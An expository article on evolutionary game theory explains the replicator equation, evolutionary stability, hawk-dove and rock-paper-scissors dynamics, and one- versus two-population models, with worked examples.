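# Replicator dynamics and learning from sampled payoffs

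## What are the replicator equation, evolutionary stability and a payoff sample?

Evolutionary game theory is the mathematical study of large populations whose members interact repeatedly, and in which behaviours that bring high payoffs become more common. Biologists developed it to explain animal behaviour, with payoffs standing for numbers of offspring. Economists later applied it to people, who take up or drop a behaviour because of the payoffs it brings. Its best-known formula, the replicator equation, gives the rate at which each behaviour spreads or declines when its growth depends on its average payoff. But people rarely see average payoffs. They see the results of a few encounters, in which luck can make the worse choice look better. The theory of learning from sampled payoffs is about where a population of such people ends up, and whether the replicator equation predicts the same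 outcome.

The field began when Maynard Smith and Price (1973), in *The Logic of Animal Conflict*, asked why many snakes wrestle their rivals without using their fangs. Their answer introduced the idea of a strategy that no rare alternative can outdo. Taylor and Jonker (1978), in *Evolutionarily Stable Strategies and Game Dynamics*, then added an equation for how the shares of strategies in a population change over time. Schuster and Sigmund later took the name "replicator" from Richard Dawkins, as Sandholm (2009) recounts in *Evolutionary Game Theory*.

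### Games, strategies and payoffs

In a symmetric two-player game, both players choose from the same strategies, and each player's payoff depends only on their own choice and the other player's, not on who is player one. *Sampling Dynamics and Stable Mixing in Hawk–Dove Games* (Arigapudi, Heller and Schreiber, 2021) uses a version of the hawk-dove game with one parameter, g, between 0 and 1. In this game, two people bargain over a price. A hawk insists on better terms, while a dove accepts worse ones to get the deal done. The table shows the payoff to the player whose strategy is listed on the left.

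| | Opponent plays hawk | Opponent plays dove |
|---|---|---|
| **Hawk** | 0 | 1 + g |
| **Dove** | 1 − g | 1 |

Two doves settle on equal terms and earn 1 each. When a hawk meets a dove, the hawk earns 1 + g and the dove earns 1 − g. Two hawks earn nothing, because their bargaining is likely to break down.

Biologists usually write the game with two numbers, the value V of a contested resource and the cost C of an injury, with C larger than V. Two doves get V/2 each, a hawk gets V against a dove, which gets 0, and two hawks get (V − C)/2 each on average. Adding (C − V)/2 to every payoff and dividing by C/2 gives the table above with g = V/C. Neither step changes which strategy does better. In a game with g = 0.8, for example, C is 1.25 times V.

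A pure strategy is a fixed choice, such as always playing hawk. A mixed strategy gives each choice a probability, such as 4/5 for hawk, and the player chooses at random according to these probabilities at each encounter.

Now take a large population in which each member plays a pure strategy for the time being and meets opponents at random. The list of shares using each strategy is the population state. In the hawk-dove game one number is enough: x, the share of hawks. A strategy's expected payoff is its average payoff against an opponent drawn at random from the current population, so

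hawk: x · 0 + (1 − x)(1 + g) = (1 + g)(1 − x)

dove: x(1 − g) + (1 − x) · 1 = 1 − gx

and the difference, hawk minus dove, is

1 + g − x − gx − 1 + gx = g − x.

The last expression shows that hawks get a higher average payoff than doves when they make up less than a share g of the population, because there are enough doves to exploit. Above g, hawks meet each other too often and do worse than doves. The two payoffs are equal at x = g, the equal-payoff point. Everyone does worse there than in a population of doves. With g = 0.8, each player's expected payoff is 1 − g² = 0.36, compared with 1 if all were doves.

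However, a hawk's realised payoff, which is what it gets from one encounter, is either 0 or 1 + g, never (1 + g)(1 − x).

In a Nash equilibrium, no player can gain by changing only their own strategy. In a symmetric game, where u(q, p) is the expected payoff of strategy q against an opponent using p, p is a Nash equilibrium if u(p, p) ≥ u(q, p) for every q. The equilibrium is strict if u(p, p) > u(q, p) for every q other than p. Only a pure strategy can be a strict equilibrium, because all the pure strategies used in an equilibrium mixture earn the same payoff against it.

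The stag hunt, another standard game, has two strict equilibria, one where everyone hunts hare and one where everyone hunts stag. A hare hunter always earns 1, while a stag hunter earns 2 if the partner also hunts stag and 0 otherwise. Switching alone therefore lowers a player's payoff from 1 to 0 in the first equilibrium and from 2 to 1 in the second. The hawk-dove game has no strict equilibrium in which everyone plays the same action, because a lone hawk among doves earns 1 + g while the doves earn 1, and a lone dove among hawks earns 1 − g while the hawks earn 0. Its only symmetric equilibrium is the mixture in which a fraction g of players are hawks.

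This holds for one population whose members cannot tell which of the two roles they are in. If buyers always meet sellers, there are two populations, each with its own share of hawks. Buyers insisting and sellers giving way is then a strict equilibrium, and so is the reverse.

### Evolutionary stability

A Nash equilibrium rules out strategies that do better. It does not rule out strategies that do equally well, and these can be a threat once they spread. An evolutionarily stable strategy (ESS) is a pure or mixed strategy that, once common, resists invasion by a small group using any other strategy. Suppose a share ε of the population has switched from p to q. The residents and the invaders now earn

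residents: (1 − ε) u(p, p) + ε u(p, q)

invaders: (1 − ε) u(q, p) + ε u(q, q)

When ε is small, nearly every encounter is with a resident, and the terms in u(p, p) and u(q, p) settle the matter unless they are equal. The definition therefore comes down to two conditions, which must hold for every q other than p:

- Equilibrium condition: u(p, p) ≥ u(q, p). No invader does better than a resident against residents.
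- Stability condition: if u(q, p) = u(p, p), then u(p, q) > u(q, q). An invader who ties against residents does worse than a resident against invaders.

Maynard Smith and Price gave a biological reason for the stability condition. An invader that ties against residents can still multiply by chance, through genetic drift, until invaders often meet each other. It then matters whether residents or invaders do better against an invader.

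Maynard Smith and Price ran a computer simulation of five fighting strategies, including Hawk, which always escalates, Mouse, which never escalates and flees from danger, and Retaliator, which escalates (with high probability) only when its opponent has done so. Hawk is not an ESS, since Hawks averaged −19.5 against each other while a Mouse averaged 19.5 against a Hawk. Maynard Smith and Price counted Retaliator as an ESS because no rival did better in a population of Retaliators, though they noted that Mouse did equally well. Retaliator falls just short of the strict definition. Both strategies earned 29.0 against Retaliator, so Retaliator would have to do better against Mouse than Mouse does against itself, but both earned 29.0 there too. Retaliator is therefore what Sandholm calls neutrally stable, at least against Mouse.

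The hawk-dove mixture passes without trouble. A player who plays hawk with probability p, against an opponent who does so with probability q, earns the dove payoff plus p times the hawk's advantage:

u(p, q) = 1 − gq + p(g − q).

Set the resident strategy to p = g. Against a resident the term g − q becomes g − g = 0, so every strategy earns the same 1 − g² and the equilibrium condition holds with equality throughout. The stability condition has to decide, and it does:

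u(g, q) − u(q, q) = (g − q)(g − q) = (g − q)²,

which is positive for every q other than g. With g = 0.8, the resident's margin is 0.64 when the invader always plays dove and only 0.04 when the invader always plays hawk.

The stag hunt's half-stag, half-hare mixture is not evolutionarily stable, even though both choices earn 1 against it. Against an opponent who always hunts stag, a resident who mixes earns 1.5, while an invader who always hunts stag earns 2. Some games have no ESS, including rock-paper-scissors when a loss lowers a player's payoff by more than a win raises it.

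A mixture of 80 percent hawk and 20 percent dove can mean that every individual plays hawk 80 percent of the time, or that 80 percent of individuals always play hawk and the rest always play dove. An evolutionarily stable strategy is a property of the rule an individual follows. An evolutionarily stable state is a population state whose shares satisfy the same conditions when we treat them as a mixed strategy, whether or not any individual mixes. Maynard Smith and Price use the abbreviation ESS for the strategy, while Taylor and Jonker use it for the state.

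The algebra is the same in the two cases, but what happens after an invasion can differ. Suppose a group with its own proportions of hawks and doves enters a population in which nobody mixes. The group's average payoff may be higher than the residents', but its hawks and doves earn different amounts, so its proportions soon change. Taylor and Jonker point out that the group could keep its advantage only if its more successful members shared some of their gains with the others. This problem doesn't arise when each individual mixes. In models of learning, people generally use one pure strategy until they revise it, so the evolutionarily stable state is usually the relevant concept.

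### The replicator equation

Evolutionary stability says which mixtures resist small invasions. It gives no path and no speed. The replicator equation gives both:

dxᵢ/dt = xᵢ (Fᵢ(x) − F̄(x))

Here xᵢ is the share of the population using strategy i, and dxᵢ/dt is the rate at which that share changes. Fᵢ(x) is the expected payoff of strategy i when the population state is x. F̄(x) is the population's average payoff, the sum of each strategy's expected payoff times its share. A strategy's share grows when the strategy earns more than average and shrinks when it earns less. Because of the factor xᵢ, a strategy with twice the share of another and the same payoff advantage gains users twice as fast.

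Taylor and Jonker derived the equation from simple population growth. If individuals using strategy i multiply at rate Fᵢ, the whole population multiplies at the average rate F̄. The share of individuals using i then grows at rate Fᵢ − F̄, regardless of the population's total size.

With two strategies the equation becomes shorter. The hawks' advantage over the average is (1 − x) times their advantage over the doves, since hawks themselves make up a share x of that average. In the hawk-dove game this gives

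dx/dt = x(1 − x)(g − x).

When g = 0.8, the share of hawks rises at a rate of 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.075 per unit of time at x = 0.5, and falls at a rate of 0.009 at x = 0.9. It does not change at x = 0, x = 0.8 or x = 1, which are called resting points. At x = 0.8 the share is constant because hawks and doves earn equal payoffs. Payoffs are far from equal at x = 0 and x = 1, but the share stays constant there because one strategy has no users to reproduce it. A single hawk introduced into a population of doves would soon multiply. A resting point is asymptotically stable if the population returns to it after any small disturbance, which is true here only of x = 0.8.

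### Inflow, outflow and the mean dynamic

Births and deaths naturally explain how the mix of strategies changes among snakes, but people change strategy by deciding to. Sandholm (2015), in *Population Games and Deterministic Evolutionary Dynamics*, derives the equations from those decisions. Each member of the population occasionally gets a chance to change strategy. A rule, which he calls a revision protocol, gives the probability of switching from each strategy to each other one. The mean dynamic is the differential equation that sets the expected rate of change in each strategy's use equal to the inflow of people who adopt it minus the outflow of people who abandon it.

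In the hawk-dove game, let a be the probability that a revising dove becomes a hawk and b the probability that a revising hawk becomes a dove. Both may depend on x. If each person revises once per unit of time on average, then

dx/dt = (1 − x) a − x b.

Suppose 600 people in a population of 1,000 are hawks and the rest are doves. In a tenth of a unit of time, about 40 doves and 60 hawks revise. With a = 0.30, 12 of those doves become hawks, and with b = 0.25, 15 of those hawks become doves. The number of hawks falls by three, so x falls by 0.003, a rate of 0.03 per unit of time.

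Under some rules, a reviser's choice does not depend on their current strategy. If w(x) is the probability that a reviser chooses hawk under such a rule, then the inflow is w(x), the outflow is x, and the mean dynamic is dx/dt = w(x) − x. Its rest points are the values of x where w(x) = x.

A mean dynamic is at rest when as many people switch one way as the other, though individuals may keep switching. This condition does not involve payoffs directly, so whether payoffs are also equal at rest depends on the rule behind a, b or w. Some rules, such as copying others with a probability proportional to the payoff gap, have the replicator equation as their mean dynamic. Other rules lead to different equations, with different resting points.

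A real population is finite and its members revise at random, so x fluctuates around the smooth curve given by the mean dynamic. According to the textbook chapter *Mean Dynamics*, the curve approximates x well when the population is large, each member revises rarely, and the time span is finite.

In a population of N people, one person's switch moves the state by only 1/N. When N is large, many people revise independently over a short interval while the state hardly changes, so chance differences among their revisions mostly cancel out. *Deterministic Approximation of Stochastic Evolution in Games* (Benaïm and Weibull, 2003) shows that, over a fixed time span, the probability that any share strays from the curve by ε or more is at most a constant times exp(−cε²N), where c is a positive constant, so the bound shrinks exponentially as N grows.

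If many people revise their strategies at once, they all react to the same state and the population can overshoot. Taylor and Jonker found something similar when they replaced continuous growth with separate generations. An evolutionarily stable state was then no longer guaranteed to be dynamically stable.

The limit on time is needed because very unlikely runs of luck do happen if one waits long enough. Sandholm notes that if every switch always has some positive probability, the population visits every possible state again and again. Under pure imitation, once the last dove has copied a hawk, there is no dove left to copy. Benaïm and Weibull show that a finite population of imitators therefore ends up with everyone playing the same strategy, with probability one, even in a game where the mixture is stable under the mean dynamic. In a large population this can take so long that it hardly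 matters in practice, because the time spent near a stable mixture grows exponentially with N.

### A payoff sample

The replicator equation uses expected payoffs, but learners observe realised ones. A payoff sample of size k consists of k realised payoffs for each strategy, each from an encounter with a different randomly drawn opponent. The learner then compares the strategies' average payoffs. According to Arigapudi and colleagues, a newcomer can get such a sample by trying each strategy k times or by watching what established players earned in k encounters using each strategy. Either way, the newcomer doesn't need to know the payoff table or the share of hawks.

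In the smallest sample, k = 1, a learner sees one payoff for each strategy. With g = 0.8, a hawk earns 1.8 against a dove and 0 against another hawk, while a dove earns 1 against a dove and 0.2 against a hawk, so the learner sees one of four pairs of payoffs. At the equal-payoff point, x = 0.8, each opponent is a hawk with probability 0.8, and the pairs have the following probabilities.

| Hawk's payoff | Dove's payoff | Hawk minus dove | Probability |
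|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8 | 1 | +0.8 | 0.04 |
| 1.8 | 0.2 | +1.6 | 0.16 |
| 0 | 1 | −1.0 | 0.16 |
| 0 | 0.2 | −0.2 | 0.64 |

The differences, weighted by their probabilities, sum to zero because the expected payoffs are equal. But dove comes out ahead in 80 percent of samples, usually by only 0.2, while hawk's rarer leads are mostly large. A learner who attends only to which payoff was higher will therefore lean towards dove, even though neither strategy is better at this point. One who responds more strongly to bigger differences may not lean at all. Larger samples reduce this contrast. With k = 2, the hawk average can be 0, 0.9 or 1.8 and the dove average 0.2, 0.6 or 1, and as k grows both averages approach the expected payoffs.

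If everyone in a large population revises in this way, based on one or a few payoffs at a time, does the share of hawks reach g?

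## When does the replicator equation end in one strategy and when in a mixture?

The replicator equation is the benchmark for learners who see only samples, because it shows where a population goes when expected payoffs alone drive the changes. With two strategies, one can take over, the two can coexist at fixed shares, or either can take over depending on where the population starts. A little algebra is enough to determine which case applies.

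### Two strategies

Call the strategies A and B. Let x be the share of the population using A, and let D(x) be A's expected payoff minus B's. The replicator equation is then

dx/dt = x(1 − x) D(x).

While both strategies have users, x(1 − x) is positive, so it affects only the speed of change, and the sign of D(x) sets the direction. When players meet at random in pairs, D(x) is a straight line in x, so it crosses zero at most once unless A and B always earn the same. The values D(0) and D(1) therefore determine the outcome. D(0) is the advantage of a lone A user in a population of B users, and D(1) is the advantage of A users over a lone B user.

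| D(0) | D(1) | Where the population ends if both strategies have users |
|---|---|---|
| positive | positive | Everyone uses A |
| negative | negative | Everyone uses B |
| positive | negative | A and B coexist at the point where D(x) = 0 |
| negative | positive | Everyone uses A or everyone uses B, depending on the start |

In the prisoner's dilemma, one strategy always does better. *Introduction to Evolutionary Game Theory* (Sigmund, 2011) describes a version in which each of two players decides whether to give the other 15 dollars at a cost of 5 dollars to themselves. Givers earn 5 less than non-givers whatever the partner does, so D(x) = −5 for every x. A population that starts with half givers has fewer than 1 percent left after one unit of time. The average payoff is 10x, so it falls from 5 to almost nothing.

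In the hawk-dove game, D(x) = g − x. This is positive at x = 0, where it equals g, and negative at x = 1, where it equals g − 1, so the population goes to the mixture x = g from every start that includes both hawks and doves. With g = 0.8, populations that start with 1 percent hawks and 99 percent hawks both end at 80 percent. Close to x = g, the remaining distance shrinks at the rate g(1 − g), which is 0.16 here, so it halves about every 4.3 units of time.

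Sigmund's snowdrift game works the same way. Two players each get 40 dollars if at least one of them pays a fee of 30 dollars. If both pay, they split the fee and earn 25 each. If only one pays, the payer earns 10 and the other earns 40. If neither pays, both get nothing. The advantage of paying is 10 − 25x, where x is the share of payers, so the population settles at 40 percent payers. Everyone then earns 16 on average, compared with 25 if everyone paid.

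The last row of the table needs a game in which it pays to do what others do. Suppose that a joint project pays 10 to each of two people who both join, and nothing to someone who joins alone, while working alone always pays 3. This is the stag hunt with bigger rewards. The rows of the payoff table are (10, 0) for joining and (3, 3) for working alone, so D(x) = 10x − 3 and

dx/dt = x(1 − x)(10x − 3).

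At x = 0.3 both choices earn 3 and the population is at rest, but this balance is unstable. At x = 0.31 joiners earn 3.1, so more people join, which raises the payoff to joining until everyone has joined and earns 10. At x = 0.29 joiners earn 2.9, and the population ends with everybody working alone and earning 3. Any small gap from 0.3 grows exponentially at a rate of 2.1 per unit of time, doubling about every 0.33 units.

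The basin of attraction of a resting point is the set of starting points that lead to it. A resting point with a high payoff can have a small basin. In another of Sigmund's games, two players who both choose A earn 2 each, and two who both choose B earn 1 each. If they choose differently, the A player loses 100 and the B player gets 0. Here D(x) = 103x − 101, so A takes over only if more than 98 percent of the population already uses it.

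Repeated play can move the threshold the other way. Suppose the same two people play the prisoner's dilemma for m rounds on average. Some players use tit for tat, which means they give in the first round and then copy the partner's last move, and the rest never give. Tit for tat takes over when its share exceeds 1/(2(m − 1)), which is about 6 percent when m is 10. When m is 1.5 or less, the threshold is at least 100 percent, so tit for tat can't spread.

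Random shocks to payoffs can push a population across a threshold, but *The long-run behavior of the stochastic replicator dynamics* shows that in coordination games the population still almost surely ends up in a strict equilibrium.

### Resting points and Nash equilibria

With three or more strategies, a straight line no longer determines the outcome, but the folk theorem of evolutionary game theory gives general links between the replicator equation and Nash equilibrium. A population state is interior if every strategy has some users. A resting point is stable if a population that starts close enough to it stays close, and asymptotically stable if the population also converges to it.

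Hofbauer and Sigmund (2003), in *Evolutionary Game Dynamics*, state the theorem in four parts:

- Every Nash equilibrium is a resting point.
- Every strict equilibrium is asymptotically stable.
- If a population starts in the interior and converges to some state, that state is a Nash equilibrium.
- Every stable resting point is a Nash equilibrium.

In a Nash equilibrium, every strategy in use earns the average payoff, so no share changes. In a strict equilibrium, the strategy that everyone uses earns more than any other. Since expected payoffs change smoothly with the shares, this remains true in nearby states, so the strategy's share grows back after a small loss.

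Sigmund proves the last two parts with one argument. If a state is not a Nash equilibrium, some strategy earns more than the population average by at least a fixed margin in all nearby states. If anyone uses that strategy, its share grows exponentially while the population stays near that state. A share cannot grow exponentially forever, so the population has to leave. For example, with g = 0.8, the share of hawks in a population of doves grows from one in a thousand to one in a hundred in about three units of time.

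The converse of each of the four statements is false, even in games with only two strategies. A population of doves is at rest but is not a Nash equilibrium. The hawk-dove mixture x = g is asymptotically stable but is not a strict equilibrium, because every strategy earns the same against it. In the joint project, x = 0.3 is an unstable Nash equilibrium.

There are also Nash equilibria that no interior population ever approaches. Suppose two people earn 1 each if both sign a contract, and otherwise earn nothing. Nobody signing is a Nash equilibrium, because a lone signer gains nothing by signing. But if a share x of the population signs, signers earn x on average and everyone else earns 0, so

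dx/dt = x²(1 − x).

This is positive at every state with some signers and some non-signers, so a population with any signers at all ends with everyone signing.

By the folk theorem, if an interior population converges, it converges to a Nash equilibrium, though it may never converge.

### Why an ESS attracts

The folk theorem also doesn't identify the mixed equilibria to which a population returns. Evolutionary stability gives a partial answer. Taylor and Jonker proved, under an extra condition, that an evolutionarily stable state is asymptotically stable. Zeeman, in *Population Dynamics from Game Theory* (1980), proved it without the condition, using a Lyapunov function, a quantity that rises as long as the population is changing. If this quantity has a single maximum nearby, the population has to end there.

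Let p be the evolutionarily stable state, with shares p₁, p₂, and so on up to pₙ. The function is the product of the current shares, each raised to the power of its share in p:

V(x) = x₁^p₁ · x₂^p₂ · … · xₙ^pₙ

Because the powers add up to 1, V is largest when the current shares equal the powers, that is, at x = p. It remains to show that V rises. The growth rate of a product of powers is the sum of the growth rates of its factors, each multiplied by its power. Under the replicator equation, the share xᵢ grows at the rate Fᵢ(x) − F̄(x), so V grows at the rate

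p₁(F₁ − F̄) + … + pₙ(Fₙ − F̄) = u(p, x) − u(x, x).

The right-hand side is the payoff the mixture p would earn in the current population, minus the population's average payoff. We can describe any state x close to p as a population in which most people use p and a small group uses some other mixture q. By the definition of an ESS, the p users then earn more than the q users, and so more than the average. V therefore rises in every other state near p, and the population returns to p.

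If p is interior, all strategies earn the same against it. Every invader then ties with the residents in the equilibrium condition, so the stability condition must hold against every invader: u(p, x) > u(x, x) for every state x other than p. V therefore rises from any interior start other than p, and the whole interior is the basin of attraction of p. The inequality also rules out a second ESS.

In the hawk-dove game, V = x^g (1 − x)^(1 − g), and its growth rate is

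g(1 − x)(g − x) − (1 − g)x(g − x) = (g − x)².

This is the same margin by which the mixture g beat an invader who plays hawk with probability x. With g = 0.8, V is 0.50 when half the population are hawks and 0.58 when 90 percent are, and it peaks at 0.61 when x = 0.8.

An ESS at the edge, where some strategies have no users, may attract only nearby states. In the joint project, everyone joining is an ESS. This ESS puts all its weight on joining, so V equals x, which rises only when x is above 0.3.

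### Attracting without being an ESS

With two strategies, a resting point is asymptotically stable exactly when it is an evolutionarily stable state. With three, a state can be asymptotically stable without being evolutionarily stable. Zeeman gave an example, whose payoffs are easiest to read in Szabó and Fáth's survey, *Evolutionary games on graphs*. Each entry in the table is the payoff to the strategy on the left.

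| | Against A | Against B | Against C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 0 | 6 | −4 |
| **B** | −3 | 0 | 5 |
| **C** | −1 | 3 | 0 |

When each strategy has a third of the population, all three earn 2/3, so the population is at rest. If a small group of A players invades, they earn the same against residents as the residents do. But against an A player, a resident who mixes equally earns −4/3 on average, while another A player earns 0. The invaders do better, so the equal mixture is not an ESS.

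The replicator equation nevertheless brings the population back. Near the equal mixture, disturbances shrink at a rate of 1/3 per unit of time as the population spirals inward. Zeeman's explanation is that extra A players have a slight advantage at first, but they also help C grow, which removes the advantage. B then grows at the expense of C, and the cycle continues with smaller and smaller swings. The definition of an ESS compares residents with one invading group of fixed composition, so it does not account for changes in composition that undo the invasion.

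In this game, the equal mixture attracts only some interior starts, whereas it would attract all of them if it were an ESS. The others converge to everyone playing A, which is a strict equilibrium because A earns 0 against itself, while B earns −3 and C earns −1 against A.

### Three fates of a mixture in rock-paper-scissors

An interior mixture need not be an attractor. Rock-paper-scissors, in which each strategy beats one rival and loses to the other, shows the range of possibilities. Let a win have payoff w, a loss −c and a tie 0.

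| | Against rock | Against scissors | Against paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Rock** | 0 | w | −c |
| **Scissors** | −c | 0 | w |
| **Paper** | w | −c | 0 |

The only Nash equilibrium is one third of each. To see what happens around it, we can follow the product of the three shares, V = r · s · p, where r, s and p are the shares of rock, scissors and paper. It peaks at 1/27 when the shares are equal and falls to zero when any strategy disappears. Sigmund shows that it grows at the rate

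½(w − c) [(r − s)² + (s − p)² + (p − r)²].

The bracket is positive unless the three shares are equal, so the sign of w − c decides everything:

- If a win earns more than a loss costs, V rises and the population spirals in to equal shares from every interior start. The mixture is an ESS.
- If wins and losses are the same size, V never changes. The population moves forever around a closed loop on which V has its starting value.
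- If a loss costs more than a win earns, V falls and the population spirals outwards towards the edge.

Hofbauer and Sigmund illustrate the last case with w = 0.55 and c = 1. If 50 percent of the population play rock, 30 percent scissors and 20 percent paper, V is 0.03 and falls at about 3 percent per unit of time. With w = 1 and c = 0.55, V rises at the same rate from the same start.

An outward spiral keeps cycling from nearly all rock to nearly all paper to nearly all scissors, without settling on a single strategy. The population stays close to all rock for a long time, until paper, which beats rock, has grown from a tiny share to a large one. It then moves quickly to nearly all paper and stays there even longer. While rock is nearly universal, paper's share grows at the rate w and scissors' share shrinks at the rate c. Once paper has taken over, scissors grows at the rate w, so it takes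 c/w times as long to recover as it spent shrinking. With w = 0.55 and c = 1, each stay eventually lasts about 1.8 times as long as the one before. In a finite population, one of the strategies would sooner or later lose its last user during such a stay.

Biologists have found both outcomes. Male side-blotched lizards have three inherited ways of seeking mates, and all three persist. Some males guard one female closely, others guard several less closely, and others roam and mate with unguarded females. Three laboratory strains of the bacterium *E. coli*, one of which makes a toxin, also form a cycle in which each strain beats one of the others and loses to the third, but only one strain survives, according to Sigmund.

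Zeeman extended the result to circular games in which every win and every loss can have a different size. His condition is the sign of the determinant of the payoff table, after adjusting each column so that a strategy earns 0 against itself. (Adding the same amount to every payoff in a column leaves the replicator equation unchanged, because it raises everyone's payoff equally.) For circular games the determinant is simple:

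determinant = product of the three wins − product of the three losses.

If it is positive, every path that starts in the interior converges to the mixture. If it is zero, all other interior paths are closed loops around the mixture. If it is negative, all other interior paths move away from the mixture towards the edge.

Szabó and Fáth's survey includes a family of games with a parameter α, in which the wins are 4, 6 and 8 − α and the losses are α − 2, 4 and 2. When α = 5, the product of the wins is 72 and the product of the losses is 24, so the mixture attracts. When α = 6.5, both products are 36, and the population moves in closed loops. When α = 7.5, the products are 12 and 44, so the mixture repels. The mixture is an ESS only when α is below 3.5. Between 3.5 and 6.5, it is not an ESS but still attracts every interior starting point of the circular game.

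The condition also corrected a mistake by Taylor and Jonker, who had relied on computer drawings. They described a game with a similar adjustable number, α, and claimed that the mixture attracts at α = 3 and that a small attracting loop appears when α is slightly higher. Zeeman calculated the determinant as 9(3 − α). It is zero at α = 3, so the population moves in closed loops there. When α is above 3, the population moves away from the mixture from every other interior start. No game with three strategies has an isolated loop that attracts nearby paths under the replicator equation. Games with four strategies can have one, and some also show chaotic movement in computer simulations.

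When the shares move in a closed loop, their averages over the loop equal the shares at the equal-payoff point. Each share returns to its starting value, so its growth rate averages zero. Each strategy's average payoff over the loop must therefore equal the population's, which is possible only at those average shares. A population can thus use each strategy a third of the time on average without ever settling at one third. In an outward spiral, by contrast, the averages keep moving because the population stays near each strategy for longer and longer.

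Closed loops depend on wins and losses balancing exactly, and random noise or updating in discrete steps can break them. But they are typical of zero-sum games, in which one player's gain is the other's loss. According to *Disc Game Dynamics* (2025), the replicator equation for symmetric zero-sum games reduces to coupled oscillators, similar to connected pendulums that swing without friction.

### One population for each role

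Everything so far has assumed a single population. Suppose instead that buyers always meet sellers. Let x be the share of hawks among buyers and y the share among sellers. The payoff table of the hawk-dove game stays the same, but a buyer's payoff now depends on the sellers' behaviour. A hawkish buyer earns g − y more than a dovish one, and a hawkish seller earns g − x more than a dovish one. If buyers' strategies spread only among buyers and sellers' strategies only among sellers, the replicator equation becomes a pair:

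dx/dt = x(1 − x)(g − y)

dy/dt = y(1 − y)(g − x)

The state x = y = g is still a resting point and a Nash equilibrium. If the two populations start with exactly the same share of hawks, they stay equal, both equations reduce to the one-population equation, and both shares go to g. To see what happens otherwise, let x = g + a and y = g + b, with a and b small. Keeping only the largest terms gives

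da/dt = −g(1 − g) b

db/dt = −g(1 − g) a.

Adding the two equations shows that a + b shrinks at the rate g(1 − g), and subtracting them shows that a − b grows at the same rate. The eigenvalues at the mixture are therefore −g(1 − g) and +g(1 − g), or −0.16 and +0.16 when g = 0.8. An excess of hawks shared by both populations shrinks, but if one population has slightly more hawks than the other, the difference doubles about every 4.3 units of time. The mixture is therefore a saddle, a resting point that attracts in one direction and repels in another.

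In one population, an excess of hawks lowers the payoff of hawks, so the excess corrects itself. With two populations, an excess of hawks among buyers doesn't change the payoffs of hawkish buyers, but it lowers the payoffs of hawkish sellers, so more sellers become doves. This makes hawkishness more profitable for buyers, and the excess grows.

A look at the odds of being a hawk shows where this ends. The odds among buyers, x/(1 − x), grow at the rate g − y, and the odds among sellers, y/(1 − y), grow at the rate g − x. The ratio of the buyers' odds to the sellers' odds therefore grows at the rate

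(g − y) − (g − x) = x − y.

If buyers start with more hawks than sellers, x stays above y, so the ratio keeps rising until every buyer is a hawk and every seller a dove. If sellers start with more hawks, every seller ends up a hawk and every buyer a dove. When both strategies are present in both populations, the shares reach the mixture only if x exactly equals y at the start. For example, if g = 0.8 and hawks start at 52 percent of buyers and 50 percent of sellers, both shares rise at first because both are below 0.8. Once hawks exceed 80 percent of buyers, their share among sellers starts to fall and eventually drops to zero.

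The two arrangements also differ in what people earn. In the one-population mixture with g = 0.8, everyone earns 0.36 on average. When all buyers are hawks and all sellers are doves, buyers earn 1.8 and sellers 0.2, an average of 1. The average is higher with separate populations because two hawks never meet, but the division is very unequal. Economists have since tested this contrast between one and two populations in the laboratory.

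Szabó and Fáth describe the same result for animals that compete for territory. If owners meet only intruders, the population ends with hawkish owners and dovish intruders or with the reverse. Bargaining over many possible prices follows the same pattern. In *Learning, evolution and population dynamics*, Jost and Li (2018) study a game in which a buyer and a seller each name a whole number from 0 to 50. They make a deal if the buyer's number is at least as high as the seller's. The buyer then earns 50 minus their own number, and the seller earns the number they named. Any price that both sides name is an equilibrium. The mixed equilibria are unstable under the replicator equation, and the starting shares determine which price the two populations end up with.

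Hofbauer and Sigmund also consider a single population whose members switch between the two roles and can make their choice depend on the role. A strategy is then a pair, such as "hawk when buying, dove when selling". Again, a mixed equilibrium cannot be an ESS, and each ESS corresponds to a strict equilibrium of the original game. The result therefore depends on people knowing which role they are in and being able to act on it, not on their being separated into two groups.

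### Why no interior mixture attracts two populations

When two populations play each other, no interior state is asymptotically stable under the replicator equation, whatever the payoffs. The hawk-dove mixture is one example of this rule.

A mixed equilibrium always has invaders that earn the same payoff as the residents against the resident population. In one population, the mixture can still be evolutionarily stable if these invaders do worse than residents against other invaders. But invading buyers meet only sellers, never each other, so the tie remains and the mixture is not evolutionarily stable. Szabó and Fáth credit Selten with the proof, published in 1980, that an ESS of a game with distinct roles must be a strict equilibrium.

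The replicator equation leads to the same conclusion by another route. We can describe each population by the logarithm of its odds, A = ln(x/(1 − x)) for buyers and B = ln(y/(1 − y)) for sellers. In the hawk-dove game,

dA/dt = g − y and dB/dt = g − x.

The speed of A depends only on the sellers' state, and the speed of B only on the buyers' state. On a graph with A on the horizontal axis and B on the vertical axis, all points at the same height move sideways at the same speed, so the sideways movement slides each row of a small patch of starting states without stretching or squeezing it. The vertical movement does the same to each column. The patch can therefore change shape but not area. If an interior state were asymptotically stable, all nearby states would move towards it and the area of a patch around it would shrink to zero, so no interior state can be asymptotically stable.

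In the one-population game, by contrast, dA/dt = g − x, so A's rate of change depends on A itself. States above the equal-payoff point move down and states below it move up, so any interval around it shrinks.

Hofbauer and Sigmund show that, for any number of strategies, a resting point of the two-population equation is asymptotically stable if and only if it is a strict equilibrium. This is because the movement preserves volume in the interior after a change in the speed at which the population moves along its paths. *Higher Order Game Dynamics* (2012) states the same rule for any number of populations. For example, the equal mixture in rock-paper-scissors with w > c attracts every interior start in one population, but not when one population always plays another.

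### Matching pennies

A game with distinct roles may have no strict equilibrium, in which case the populations have nowhere to settle. In matching pennies, two players, the matcher and the mismatcher, each show heads or tails. The matcher wins 1 from the mismatcher if the coins match and loses 1 to the mismatcher if they differ. Whatever they show, the loser would have done better to switch, so no pair of pure strategies is an equilibrium. The only equilibrium is for both to show heads half the time.

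Let x be the share of matchers who show heads and y the share of mismatchers who do. Heads earns a matcher 4y − 2 more than tails, and it earns a mismatcher 2 − 4x more. The replicator equations are

dx/dt = x(1 − x)(4y − 2)

dy/dt = y(1 − y)(2 − 4x).

If most matchers show heads, mismatchers turn to tails. Matchers follow them to tails, mismatchers then go back to heads, and the chase starts again. The question is whether the chase winds down. It doesn't, because the quantity

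H = x(1 − x) · y(1 − y)

never changes. Its growth rate is the sum of two terms, (1 − 2x)(4y − 2) and (1 − 2y)(2 − 4x), which cancel exactly. Each path therefore stays on a curve along which H is constant, and these curves are closed loops around the point where both shares are one half.

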